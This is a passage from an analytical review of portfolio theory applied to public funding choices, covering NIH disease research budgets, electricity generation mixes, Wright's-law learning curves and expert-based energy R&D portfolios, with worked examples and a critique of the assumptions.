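The penalty had a similar effect on the NIH portfolios. When the researchers also left dementia out of the mortality data, the minimum-variance portfolio funded all seven groups, with shares from 5% to 31%. Higher up the frontier, the penalty was too weak to prevent concentration, and the portfolio three quarters of the way up still funded only cancer, child health, and heart, lung and blood disease.

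One reason for such a penalty is that abrupt funding changes are wasteful, since a laboratory cannot efficiently double its staff one year and halve it the next. The penalty also works like shrinkage toward the current budget, which helps only if that budget reflects some knowledge of where research is most productive. There is reason to doubt that it does. *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared NIH funding for 26 diseases with five measures of disease burden, including deaths and years of life lost. In 2019 the R² was between 0.008 and 0.051. The paper also cites *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021), which found that funding for most disease categories in 2019 was similar to its level a decade earlier. A penalty for change would partly preserve this pattern.

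### Choosing a point without a riskless asset

Bisias and colleagues point out that biomedical research has no riskless asset, like Treasury bills in finance, that would make one portfolio the best choice for everyone. Society therefore has to agree on how much expected health it would give up for a narrower range of outcomes before anyone can use the model to choose a single portfolio.

This choice matters a great deal because the share for heart, lung and blood disease runs from zero to 100% along the frontier. The researchers did not estimate society's risk aversion. Their portfolios at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the frontier are reference points, and there is no particular reason to treat the midpoint as the right budget.

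It is also unclear why a government should be averse to this kind of risk. The study's standard deviation measures how unevenly mortality improved over time, and a legislator has little reason to prefer a steady fall in deaths to an uneven one that saves more people overall. Without risk aversion, however, the model's optimal portfolio would put the entire budget into heart, lung and blood disease, so risk aversion is again a substitute for diminishing returns.

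Scientists may even like some kinds of uncertainty. In a choice experiment with active biomedical researchers, Carson and coauthors found that scientists preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. Applying the scientists' preferences to NIH's review process would change about 10% of marginal funding decisions. Disagreement among reviewers is different from variance in health outcomes, but the mean-variance rule would probably penalize many of the projects on which reviewers disagree.

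### What 24 overlapping returns can support

The model needs seven expected returns and 28 variances and covariances. For each disease group, the researchers had 24 returns, one for each year from 1980 to 2003. But each return covers five annual changes in mortality and shares four of them with the next year's return, so the 24 returns come from only 28 annual changes. If those changes are independent, the returns contain about as much information as five separate observations.

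That is very little data for estimating risk, since the standard error of a variance estimated from five observations is about 70% of the variance itself. Five separate observations of seven groups would also give a covariance matrix with no inverse, because some combinations of groups would seem to have no risk. The overlapping windows make this problem harder to see but don't supply the missing information.

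The highest average return, 9.8 for heart, lung and blood disease, is more reliable. No group's standard deviation is above 3.8, so the standard error of any group's average is at most 3.8/√5, or about 1.7. The 9.8 is almost six times that, so chance is unlikely to explain the large fall in deaths from these diseases. It is more doubtful that NIH research caused the fall.

The returns also reflect old research. The lag for heart, lung and blood disease is 16 years, so the last return, for 2003, is attributed to research that NIH paid for in 1987. Bisias and colleagues accept that future returns depend on current research, and say that funders should combine the model with the judgment of researchers and clinicians.

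### Whether the research caused the change

The return formula attributes the whole change in mortality to NIH, but over the same period fewer Americans smoked, drug companies developed new heart medicines, and incomes rose. The researchers controlled for real income when they chose the lags, but not when they calculated the returns. If other causes account for half of the fall in heart, lung and blood deaths, that group's return drops from 9.8 to 4.9. The published portfolios imply a return of about 5 for child health, so the two groups would be roughly level if all of the improvement in child health is still attributed to NIH.

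The regression is weak evidence that NIH funding reduced death rates, because funding grew over the decades while death rates from many diseases fell. Two series with steady trends can fit each other closely at almost any lag, even if neither affects the other.

Even if NIH research had caused the entire fall, dividing total benefit by total spending gives the average return on past money, while a funder deciding where to move money needs the return on the next dollar. The researchers treat the two as equal by assuming that benefits rise in proportion to funding, though they expect diminishing returns in practice and note that no disease can improve beyond a cure. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, reports NIH data in which scientific return peaks at about $400,000 of funding a year per lead investigator. This is evidence that returns fall within a laboratory,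 but a disease field could avoid that for a time by funding more laboratories, if enough good ones applied.

The negative return for the nervous system comes largely from dementia. Deaths attributed to dementia grew quickly, and during the period a change in the international classification of diseases moved dementia from mental disorders to diseases of the nervous system. The researchers counted all dementia deaths in the nervous-system group to keep the series consistent, then repeated the analysis without them. Excluding them raised the nervous system's share of the budget from zero to 27% in the portfolio a quarter of the way up the frontier.

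A rise in dementia deaths may mean that past research has not yet found a treatment, or that more people are living long enough to develop the disease, so it does not show that dementia research is a bad investment. Heart research can contribute to the rise, because a person saved from one disease eventually dies of another. Suppose a treatment prevents a fatal heart attack at 60, and the patient dies of cancer at 80, when the life table gives another 9 years. The heart group gains 22 years and the cancer group loses 9, although cancer treatment has not become worse. Bisias and colleagues describe this effect in a thought experiment in which scientists cure one of two diseases.

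Their general reply is that such results are anomalies worth investigating, and that they would rather report them than correct them. A funder who does not believe a negative return can replace it with a Bayesian estimate that starts from a more plausible value. That would be sensible, but the expected return would then come from the funder's judgment, when it was supposed to come from the historical data.

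The model also mishandles research that helps several fields. The researchers assign each institute's spending to its own diseases and say that correlations will capture benefits elsewhere. Suppose the cancer institute funds molecular biology that leads to a treatment for an infection. The model credits the higher return to the infectious-disease group and none of it to cancer research. The benefit otherwise appears only as a higher correlation between the two groups, which the model treats as a drawback because it makes funding both look riskier.

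HIV shows the limits of historical returns most clearly. Deaths fell so sharply after protease inhibitors arrived in the 1990s that the researchers left HIV out of their main results as an outlier. A few extreme years would have dominated the estimates, but for a research funder, rare large successes may be most of the benefit. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV research also helped produce treatments for hepatitis C. Without HIV, the data contain no major new epidemic and give the model no basis for funding infectious-disease research.

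### Later responses and use at NIH

Bisias and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and warned against applying its results mechanically. They defended the approach as more transparent than alternatives such as politicians earmarking money for particular diseases. Lo told the Harvard Gazette that the main obstacle was data. Researchers could, for example, reconstruct a long series of disability-adjusted life years, which count time lived with illness as well as early death. This would measure health better but would not solve the problem of causation. The study also suggests tracing individual grants to the drugs and treatments that came from them, which is more promising. Bisias included the NIH work in his 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Applications of optimal portfolio management*.

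There is no clear sign that NIH has used the method to set its budget. Wallace and Rafols found that the agency used "portfolios" for strategic reviews and to account publicly for its spending, neither of which requires an optimizer. The way NIH distributes money would also make the method hard to apply. Congress provides almost all the funding through an annual spending law, according to American Action Forum's *Where Are the NIH's Funding Priorities*, and individual grants then go through competitive peer review. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, a former NIH deputy director responsible for outside grants says no single person decides on the tens of thousands of awards.

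Much of the public argument about NIH priorities concerns a different rule, under which each disease should get money in proportion to its burden. Evidence on whether NIH follows this rule is mixed. Carter and Gevorkian found almost no relationship between funding and burden, but *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* cites two studies that found a positive one. The rule is easier to apply because it needs no estimate of returns, but it doesn't account for whether more research on a disease is likely to help. By contrast, the mean-variance model favors diseases with more past progress per dollar, so it can allocate nothing to a disease that kills many people and has so far resisted treatment.

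Congress went against both rules in 2016, when it increased funding for Alzheimer's research by about 5% of the NIH budget. Carter and Gevorkian criticize the decision because the relative burden of dementia had not changed. The mean-variance model would also have counted against it, since dementia was the main reason for the nervous system's negative return. Neither objection settles whether the money was well spent, because that depends on how likely new research was to succeed where earlier research had failed, which mortality records do not show.

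## Electricity generation mixes and technologies that get cheaper with use

Power plants suit the mean-variance model better than medical research does. Their output is easy to measure, and much of their cost is fuel, which has a price history. In 1976, Dan Bar-Lev and Steven Katz analyzed American utilities' fossil fuel purchases as a portfolio. They found that most utilities diversified efficiently but took on a lot of risk, and they attributed the risk to regulation that let utilities pass costs on to customers.

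The economist Shimon Awerbuch extended the idea from fuels to whole power plants. Planners usually compare technologies by the cost of a kilowatt-hour and favor the cheapest. In *Portfolio-Based Electricity Generation Planning*, Awerbuch urged them to compare whole mixes instead. The International Energy Agency published his best-known study, written with Martin Berger, in 2003. *Versorgungssicherheit und Diversifizierung der Energieversorgung in der EU* (Berger, Awerbuch and Haas, 2003) set out the analysis at length for the Austrian government.

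### Power plants as assets

Berger and colleagues defined a plant's return as the electricity it produces per unit of cost. Gas power at 2.76 cents per kilowatt-hour has a return of 1/2.76, or 0.362 kilowatt-hours for each cent. Risk is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in costs. In the simplest version, only fuel costs vary, so wind power has no risk and corresponds to the riskless asset in a financial portfolio.

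| | Gas | Coal | Oil | Nuclear | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (cents per kWh) | 2.76 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 3.95 | 3.97 |
| Fuel cost (cents per kWh) | 1.82 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Return (kWh per cent) | 0.362 | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.253 | 0.252 |

The correlations, calculated from fuel prices from 1989 to 2000, were 0.48 for gas and coal, 0.46 for gas and oil, and 0.24 for coal and oil. Uranium had a weak negative correlation with all three.

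Without wind, the frontier runs from a mix of mostly nuclear and coal, with a return of 0.295 and a risk of 0.058, to gas alone, with a risk of about 0.13. The best mix to combine with a riskless asset is 41% gas, 42% coal and 17% nuclear, which has a return of 0.325 and a risk of 0.075. If wind replaces 30% of that mix, the return falls to 0.303 and the risk to 0.052. No mix without wind could achieve that return at a risk below about 0.059. The European Union's conventional plants had the same return in 2000.

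A plant can lower the risk of a mix even if its own power is expensive, because the price of its power does not enter the variance. Moving a little money into a new plant reduces the portfolio's standard deviation whenever

ρσ < σₚ,

where σ is the new plant's standard deviation, ρ its correlation with the existing mix, and σₚ the standard deviation of that mix. For a plant with no fuel cost the left side is zero, so the condition always holds.

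Berger and colleagues conclude that adding wind need not raise the overall cost either. But their example also reduces nuclear power's share, from 40% in the EU's conventional mix to 12% in the mix with 30% wind. Wind therefore mainly replaces nuclear power, which costs almost exactly as much in these data. If it replaced gas instead, each percentage point of wind would add 0.012 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

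Defining return as the reciprocal of cost also distorts the averages. If half of a country's electricity costs 2 cents per unit and half costs 8, the average cost is 5 cents. The corresponding returns are 0.5 and 0.125, and their average, 0.3125, corresponds to a cost of 3.2 cents. Several later models avoid this problem by using cost directly.

Berger and colleagues then added maintenance and construction costs. They had no records of how much these costs vary, so they used standard deviations from financial markets. They took 8.7% from corporate bonds for fixed maintenance and 20% from large-company shares for variable maintenance and construction. They set the correlations by judgment. Cutting the main ones from 0.7 to 0.1 changed the frontier's risk by at most 13%.

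The assumed cost of wind mattered more. The main results used 3.69 cents for new turbines. When Berger and colleagues instead used another European project's estimate of 6.40 cents, limited wind to its technical potential and kept existing nuclear plants open, the EU's mix in 2000 became efficient. As with stocks, the recommendation depended heavily on the expected returns.

### A frontier that measures a different risk

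Cunha and Ferreira, in *A modified-MVA approach for sustainable electricity planning*, applied the same method to renewable power in Portugal but measured the variability of output instead of cost. They used readings taken every 15 minutes throughout 2010. The standard deviation of output per megawatt installed was 0.210 for wind, 0.281 for small hydro and 0.264 for solar. The correlations were 0.335 between wind and hydro, −0.255 between wind and solar, and −0.152 between hydro and solar. The published mixes imply relative costs of about 20 for wind, 33 for hydro and 51 for solar.

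| Mix | Wind | Small hydro | Solar | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0.21 |
| Efficient | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 22.1 | 0.19 |
| Efficient | 75.5% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 24.8 | 0.17 |
| Efficient | 69.7% | 17.0% | 13.3% | 26.4 | 0.16 |
| Safest listed | 50.0% | 20.4% | 29.6% | 31.9 | 0.14 |
| Actual, 2010 | 42.0% | 56.6% | 1.4% | 27.9 | 0.19 |

Solar power is the most expensive of the three and varies more than wind, but adding it to an all-wind system lowers the risk because solar output tends to be high when wind output is low. Solar's ρσ is −0.255 × 0.264, or about −0.07, far below wind's 0.21.

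Wind is riskless in the European study but has a risk of 0.21 in the Portuguese one, because the European study measures variation in cost and the Portuguese study measures variation in supply. A country needs steady costs and a steady supply, but neither frontier is much use until the planner has decided which risk to reduce.

### Three disputed assumptions

Andy Stirling, a critic whom Berger and colleagues answer at length, rejects the use of past fuel prices. Stirling thinks planners diversify mainly because of ignorance, since nobody can assign probabilities to events such as wars, terrorism or sudden regulation. Stirling would therefore measure the diversity of the mix directly. Berger and colleagues reply that past prices already reflect many surprises, and that the same types of event will recur even if the specific events do not. They concede that a radical change could still break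 the pattern.

Their reply is more convincing for the size of price swings than for correlations. According to the same study, the costs of gas and coal in the United States had a correlation of 0.9 over about 25 years, but −0.4 in the 1990s alone. A planner would see almost no benefit in combining the two fuels using the longer period, but a large benefit using the shorter one. With only twelve years of annual prices, the standard error of a correlation such as the 0.24 between coal and oil is about 0.3. The data also include no event like that of 2022, when Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe and prices rose to several times their earlier level.

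In *Reducing the Impacts of Energy Price Volatility Through Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, Humphreys and McClain (1998) addressed part of this problem by letting variances and covariances change over time. They found that US electric utilities were close to the minimum-variance mix. Such a model can follow gradual changes, but it cannot predict a kind of shock that has never happened.

The second dispute is about hourly demand and the grid. Teller, in *The Devil is in the Details*, objects that wind, unlike a Treasury bond, pays its return only part of the time, and that an electricity system, unlike an investor, has to meet peak demand. Backup plants add to the cost of wind, and if they burn gas they bring back the fuel risk. Berger and colleagues had assumed that wind needs no extra backup, citing studies in which a 5% to 10% share of wind hardly changed how operators run the grid. They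 also calculated a version that capped wind at 7.9%. This answers Teller for small shares of wind, but not for the 30% mix above or for another mix they recommend, which has 46% wind.

Delarue, De Jonghe and colleagues, in *Applying portfolio theory on the electricity sector*, built a model that separates the cost of installed capacity from the cost of producing electricity, requires supply to equal demand in every hour, and limits how quickly each type of plant can change its output. They applied it to Belgium using 2008 demand. The cheapest mix contained no wind. In the lowest-risk mix, wind supplied about 10% of the electricity but replaced no conventional capacity, because there was no wind in the hour of highest demand. Moving from the cheapest mix to the lowest-risk one raised costs by about 5% and cut risk by no more than about 5%.

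Delarue and colleagues also tested an offshore wind profile, which raised average output from 29% to 52% of capacity at no extra cost. Wind's share in the safest mix rose above 20%, but the lowest conventional capacity on the frontier fell only from 13.2 to 13.1 gigawatts. The size of the risk reduction is uncertain because the researchers chose the risk figures to illustrate the model. The capacity result is firmer because it comes from actual wind and demand data. Wind can still make costs steadier, as Awerbuch argued, but in this model doing so costs more.

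The third dispute is whether cost can stand in for social value. Berger and colleagues left out pollution, taxes and subsidies. In one version of their model, a mix with 60% coal and no wind beats the EU's actual mix, a result that would not suit a government trying to limit climate change. In *Efficient electricity generating portfolios for Europe*, Awerbuch and Yang (2007) included carbon dioxide emissions and found mixes for 2020 with lower cost, risk and emissions than the official projection, generally with more wind and nuclear power. deLlano-Paz (2023) combined portfolio theory with an environmental index to find European mixes that do well both economically and environmentally. These additions help, but somebody still has to decide how much a tonne of carbon dioxide or a point on the index is worth.

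A mix that is safe for a power company may be risky for its customers. Roques (2006) found that correlations between electricity, fuel and carbon prices explain why gas plants dominate private portfolios. When gas gets more expensive, electricity usually does too, so the company's profit is partly protected while customers pay more. The published version, *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalized electricity markets* (2007), suggests that long-term power contracts or cheaper capital could shift companies toward other plants. The investor's view can also reverse a fuel's ranking. Adams and Jamasb (2016), using British electricity and fuel prices and European carbon prices from 2009 to 2013, found that coal raised a portfolio's risk and lowered its return, and that a combination of gas, nuclear and wind did best.

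### Wright's law

In all these models, a planner's choices do not affect a technology's cost. That is reasonable for coal plants, but many newer technologies become cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, put this law into a mean-variance model. The cost of one unit after a further q units of production is

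c₁ = c₀ × (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^α × e^η,

where c₀ is the current cost and z₀ is cumulative production so far. The exponent α sets the speed of learning, and η is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), apart from the shock, so an α of 0.5 means a cut of 29%. Most published estimates lie between 5% and 40%, while fossil fuels and minerals show almost no long-run decline. How well the law predicts future costs is a separate question.

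The planner has to produce a total of K units using technologies A and B, which are perfect substitutes. If V is the total cost, the planner chooses the split that minimizes

E[V] + λ Var(V).

Here λ multiplies the variance without the factor of one half used earlier. The expected unit cost is c₀(z₀/(z₀ + q))^α e^(σ²/2). Unlike a stock's expected return, it depends on how much the planner decides to produce.

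### Why two opposite mixes can both look best

Way and colleagues worked through an example with two nearly identical technologies. Each has a current cost of 2 and cumulative production of 1, and the planner needs 2 more units. Technology A has a learning exponent α of 0.5 and a σ of 1.0. Technology B learns faster but is slightly less predictable, with a σ of 1.1. The table applies their formula with λ = 0.25. The expected cost and variance are calculated with an α of 0.71 for B, and the last three columns give the score for three values of B's α. Lower scores are better.

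| Share produced with A | Expected cost | Variance | Score, B at 0.70 | Score, B at 0.71 | Score, B at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.81 | 24.9 | 10.04 | 10.04 | 10.04 |
| 80% | 4.43 | 21.5 | 9.82 | 9.81 | 9.80 |
| 50% | 4.57 | 21.1 | 9.91 | 9.86 | 9.80 |
| 20% | 4.09 | 22.9 | 9.95 | 9.82 | 9.70 |
| 0% | 3.36 | 26.5 | 10.18 | 9.99 | 9.81 |

Expected cost is highest near an even split, because neither technology gains much experience, while variance is lowest there, because the two shocks partly cancel out. Adding the two curves can produce two low points, called local optima, with a worse mix between them. At an exponent of 0.71, one lies near 80% A and the other near 80% B. In the ordinary model, expected return changes in a straight line as the shares change, so there can't be a second low point.

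The best mix switches from mostly A to mostly B when B's exponent passes about 0.71. Increasing the exponent from 0.70 to 0.72 raises B's cost reduction per doubling only from 38.4% to 39.3%, a difference far too small for a planner to measure reliably. Way and colleagues warn that an estimation error in this region could lead to a mix very different from the best one.

However, a very different mix can be only slightly worse. If the true exponent is 0.72 and the planner produces 80% with A, the score is 9.80 instead of 9.70, which is about 1% worse. Larger errors are more serious. At a true exponent of 0.80, the same mix scores 9.73, while producing everything with B scores 8.49.

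### When to concentrate

With no risk aversion, the model always puts everything into one technology. In the example, technology B alone has an expected cost of 3.36, compared with 4.57 for an even split. High risk aversion favors a mix. A positive correlation between the shocks, which might arise if one invention makes both technologies cheaper, reduces the benefit of diversifying.

The amount still to be produced, K, matters as much as the speed of learning. If K is tiny compared with the amount already produced, z₀, producing it hardly changes the cost and the model becomes an ordinary Markowitz problem. When Way and colleagues set B's learning exponent at 0.65 and increased K, production stayed mostly with A until K reached about 4, then jumped to B. A small country acting alone could therefore be right to keep buying the established technology even when a group of countries buying together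 should switch.

In another example, A is an old technology with a cost of 1, cumulative production of 100 and an exponent of 0.15. B is a new technology with a cost of 2, cumulative production of 1 and an exponent of 0.2. A planner with no risk aversion should choose B only if K is above about 40, which is enough to lower B's unit cost from 2 to about 0.95. Even a highly risk-averse planner should buy only A until K reaches at least 20. Beyond that point, risk aversion favors buying some of B, because using both technologies reduces the variance.

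Discounting makes the young technology less attractive, because the planner pays the extra cost now and gets the savings later. Way and colleagues extended the example to two periods, each lasting perhaps 30 to 40 years and requiring 30 units of production. With low risk aversion and a discount rate of 0.1 per period, the best plan used only B in both periods. When the rate was 1.0 per period, or roughly 3% a year, the best plan used only A.

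The two-period model fixes the whole plan at the start. A real planner could adjust the plan after seeing how B's cost had changed in the first period, which makes a trial of B more valuable than it is in the model. The model also allows only two technologies. Way and colleagues expect many more local optima if there are more than two, so a computer search could end at a mix that is better than similar mixes but not the best overall.

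### Buying power plants and funding research

When a government orders wind turbines, it adds to cumulative production. Paying a laboratory to design a better turbine might lower the starting cost or speed up later learning, but it does not add to cumulative production. Way and colleagues suggest that their reasoning could apply to investment at any stage, including research, but their equation describes production. The equation also cannot be used for a technology that nobody has built yet, because z₀ is zero and there is no current cost to start from.

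The model does raise the question of whether further money in one field becomes more or less productive, and a research funder has to answer it. If returns diminish, as in the earlier example of two programmes, even a funder with no risk aversion should split the budget. If early work makes later work much more effective, splitting the budget could leave every field underdeveloped. Production data can help to answer the question for solar panels, but they are of little use for a research field without a product.

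Grubler and Fuss, in a case study of energy technology choices, review methods for dealing with uncertain innovation. One is mean-variance analysis, which measures the benefit of diversification to a risk-averse decision maker. Another is scenario analysis, which looks for technologies that do well in most of many possible futures. In one such study, energy efficiency and conservation were the most important and most robust option for limiting climate change. A funder can use this kind of result without estimating correlations, but it doesn't show what share of the budget each technology should get.

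## Public energy research budgets built on expert judgment

Governments fund energy research to improve the chance of cheap technology later. To estimate how much a given budget improves that chance, researchers have asked experts to forecast the cost or performance of energy technologies, usually at several levels of public research funding. Díaz Anadón and colleagues list 31 such studies. Most budget models that use these forecasts calculate the value to society of each outcome in the full probability distribution of future costs, then select the budget with the best expected result, without a penalty for variance.

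### From research spending to social benefit

Experts first estimate how likely a technology is to reach various costs by 2030, for example, if the government spends a little or a lot on researching it. An energy-economy model then takes one possible set of costs and calculates which power plants, fuels and vehicles people would use and how much society would gain. After many runs with different sets of costs, an optimizer compares the expected gain from different research budgets.

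If x is the list of research budgets and z the list of future technology costs, the funder picks x to

maximize E[B(z) | x] − κC(x),

where B is the benefit to society, C is the cost of the research, and κ allows for a dollar of research costing society more than a dollar. The vertical bar means that the probabilities of z depend on x. An ordinary investor who buys a share does not change the company's prospects, but a government that funds solar research hopes to change the prospects of solar power.

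Without a variance term, the only reasons to spread the money come from B or from how spending changes the probabilities. Suppose spending 1 on a technology gives it a 30% chance of becoming cheap, and spending 2 gives it a 45% chance. The funder has 2 to spend on two candidates. One cheap technology is worth 100, and a second adds nothing because it would compete for the same customers. Splitting the money is worth 51 and concentrating it is worth 45. If spending 2 raised the chance to 60%, concentrating would be worth 60 and would be better. But if the candidates were solar panels and batteries, which are more useful together, and having both were worth 260, splitting would be worth about 65 and would again be better. A covariance matrix doesn't show how spending changes the chance of success or how much the technologies are worth together.

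The government has to choose its research budget before anyone knows the results, while energy companies choose what to build afterwards. A project that will probably fail can still be a good investment, because companies can ignore the technology if it fails and use it widely if it works.

Detailed energy models are too slow to run again for every possible budget. To avoid this, Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015) introduced a shortcut called importance sampling in *Decision Frameworks and the Investment in R&D*. Analysts run the model once for a wide range of technology costs and then reweight the results for each budget. If a set of costs is three times as likely under a proposed budget as it was in the original sample, its result gets three times the weight.

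### Three technologies and an uncertain climate

In *Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy*, Baker and Solak (2011) applied this approach to solar panels, nuclear power and carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from power plant emissions. The experts judged individual research projects. Baker and Solak's 2011 talk, *Optimal Climate Change Policy*, lists nine projects, three for each technology, from organic solar cells to fast reactors. A project counted as a success if it met a set target, such as a particular cost and efficiency.

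The objective was to minimize the combined cost of research, emission cuts and climate damage, with research budgets of $0.2 billion, $1.5 billion and $5 billion in present value. For a given budget, the best portfolio was highly diversified, and its composition hardly changed with the risk of severe climate damage. The best total budget changed with that risk, but not always in the same direction. One likely explanation is that worse damage makes all three technologies more valuable, which affects the total budget more than its allocation.

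That model had only two periods and represented the economy and climate damage with a single equation. In *Management of Energy Technology for Sustainability*, Baker and Solak put the same three technologies into DICE, a model of the climate and the world economy. Society funds research and cuts emissions for fifty years, learns which projects worked and how harmful warming is, and then adjusts its emissions. The model maximizes expected social utility, which rises more slowly as people get richer, so it includes some risk aversion without a variance term.

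The best portfolio was again fairly stable, this time also across different climate policies. Baker and Solak also found that spending too much on research was better than spending too little. This is plausible if research costs little compared with what it can save. In another study that Díaz Anadón and colleagues review, the savings were 100 to 1,000 times the cost of the research.

But results that are stable within one model can still differ between models. As the total budget grew, the DICE-based portfolio shifted from nuclear power toward carbon capture. Another model, which Baker built with other colleagues, used forecasts from the same group of experts, but its portfolio shifted the other way.

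### A budget across six research areas

Chan and Díaz Anadón (2016), in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, calculated a much more detailed budget for the US Department of Energy. Their forecasts came from surveys of about 100 experts between 2009 and 2011, and covered 25 technologies in six research areas. The experts gave low, middle and high estimates of each technology's cost in 2030 if the government spent half the amount they recommended, the full amount, or ten times that amount.

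Chan and Díaz Anadón entered these costs in MARKAL, a model that finds the cheapest way to meet US energy demand. They used importance sampling to estimate the results of 262,144 budgets from 1,200 runs of the model, and fitted a smooth surface through the estimates. They then used an optimizer to search for the point on the surface with the highest expected economic surplus in 2030. Economic surplus is the gain to consumers and producers from buying and selling energy and related goods.

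The table lists some of the optimal budgets and actual 2009 spending, in billions of dollars a year. The last column gives the extra surplus in 2030 from adding one dollar to yearly funding, as a range from the least to the most productive area.

| Total | Fossil | Nuclear | Vehicles | Bioenergy | Solar | Storage | Return on next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (actual) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.08 | – |
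| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | $8 to $190 |
| 5.0 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.66 | $5 to $26 |
| 7.5 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 0.61 | $4 to $8 |
| 10.0 | 1.25 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 1.62 | 1.10 | 0.57 | $3.50 to $3.90 |
| 15.0 | 5.27 | 3.73 | 2.89 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.53 | about $2 |

Half of the $2.5 billion budget goes to fossil energy, even though another dollar at that budget returns $8 in fossil energy and $190 in energy storage. The optimizer could not move the money because Chan and Díaz Anadón kept each area's funding within the range its experts had considered. The fossil and nuclear experts had recommended expensive demonstration plants, so their areas had high minimums.

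As the budget grows, new money goes first to storage, solar and bioenergy, then to vehicles, and last to nuclear and fossil energy. The priorities are very similar when the goal is lower carbon dioxide emissions instead of higher surplus.

Chan and Díaz Anadón conclude that economic gains alone could justify spending more than $15 billion a year, since an additional dollar at that level would still return about $2. This conclusion is less certain than the order of priorities. The calculation compares one year of surplus with one year of spending, although the spending comes long before the benefit. It also leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes, which would lower the return, and most of the environmental benefits, which would raise it.

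The study also includes a case where penalizing variance would count against good outcomes. Chan and Díaz Anadón compared the 2009 budget with a $5.3 billion budget that their experts recommended. The larger budget raised the variance of economic surplus, mainly because good outcomes improved more than bad ones. Surplus was $48 billion higher at the 5th percentile and almost $90 billion higher at the 95th. The larger budget also raised the chance of keeping US carbon dioxide emissions below 6 billion tonnes in 2050 from 9% to 66%.

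All these figures depend on the judgment of very few people. For each research area, Chan and Díaz Anadón used the forecasts of one "representative expert" whose estimates were close to the group's average. The research team itself proposed the correlations between technologies, and assumed that many pairs were independent.

### What changes the recommended portfolio

Díaz Anadón and colleagues compared the portfolios from several such studies and found that the experts, the economic model and the decision rule all influenced the results.

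The evidence is clearest for the choice of experts. One comparison used the same economic model and decision rule with forecasts from three different teams, and the recommended portfolios differed. Stricter climate targets generally increased carbon capture's share, but not with forecasts from the University of Massachusetts. Stricter targets also left nuclear power's share unchanged or reduced it, except with forecasts from Harvard.

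The portfolio depends on the economic model used to estimate how useful a cheap technology would be. Two global energy models, GCAM and MESSAGE, produced different portfolios from the same forecasts and decision rule. Solar power received a small share in many studies, and Díaz Anadón and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects how the models handled its irregular output. Later versions of several models give wind and solar power a larger role.

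Some of the evidence on decision rules is weaker. Díaz Anadón and colleagues point to two studies that used the same forecasts and economic model but reached different portfolios. Those studies also covered different numbers of technologies, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference. Santen and Díaz Anadón's study of solar research offers a better test. It used a single electricity model to compare ignoring uncertainty, simulating it, and planning for it in stages. Each method gave a different division of money between research and building power plants.

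Tight budgets produced less diverse portfolios, and some technologies got nothing. One reason is that, with diminishing returns, a small budget can run out before returns in the best area fall to the level of the next-best one. Another is that most of these models fund projects only at a few fixed levels. If a solar project costs 2 and a more valuable carbon capture project costs 5, the funder should choose solar with a budget of 2, carbon capture alone with a budget of 5, and both with a budget of 7. Díaz Anadón and colleagues found this kind of pattern for solar research, whose share rose and fell as budgets grew. They describe solar as a possible "filler" because it can make progress with small laboratory projects, while nuclear power and carbon capture need large ones.

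### Belief dominance

A funder who averages conflicting forecasts hides the disagreement between them. In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) propose keeping the forecasts separate. They treat each plausible probability distribution of outcomes as a belief. One portfolio dominates another if its expected result is at least as good under every belief and better under at least one.

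The funder first discards every portfolio that another one dominates, then looks for projects that all the remaining portfolios share. These projects are robust choices, because for any portfolio without them, another does at least as well whichever experts are right. For the same reason, the funder can reject a project that appears in none of the remaining portfolios.

The funder can discard some portfolios before deciding how much to trust each expert. If one portfolio has a lower expected cost than another under each of three beliefs, it also has a lower expected cost under any weighted average of them.

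Baker and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, nuclear power, carbon capture, electricity from biomass, and liquid biofuels. Each could receive low, medium or high funding, which gives 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. The beliefs came from three expert elicitation projects, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard, and the Italian research institute FEEM. For each team t, the researchers used GCAM to calculate the expected total cost of each portfolio x,

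Hₜ(x) = Eₜ[A(z) | x] + 4C(x),

where A is the cost of cutting emissions enough to limit warming to about 2°C, and C is the cost of research, which they multiplied by four to reflect its cost to society.

The researchers reported thirteen undominated portfolios. The table shows five of them, with expected costs in trillions of dollars. All five have high funding for electricity from biomass.

| Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | Carbon capture | Harvard | FEEM | Massachusetts | Which rule selects it |
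|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 22.67 | 25.44 | 15.14 | Trust Massachusetts |
| Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 21.81 | 24.43 | 15.21 | Weight the teams equally |
| Medium | Medium | High | Medium | 21.51 | 24.16 | 16.16 | Minimize the largest regret |
| High | Medium | Low | High | 21.33 | 22.75 | 20.00 | Trust Harvard or FEEM, or plan for the worst |
| Low | High | Medium | Low | 22.74 | 25.47 | 15.15 | None |

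Regret is how much more a portfolio costs than the best one for the belief that turns out to be right. A funder who plans for the worst belief picks the fourth portfolio, which costs $4.9 trillion more than the best choice if the Massachusetts forecasts are right. The third portfolio's regret is at most $1.4 trillion. The decision rule can therefore matter a great deal even when everyone uses the same forecasts.

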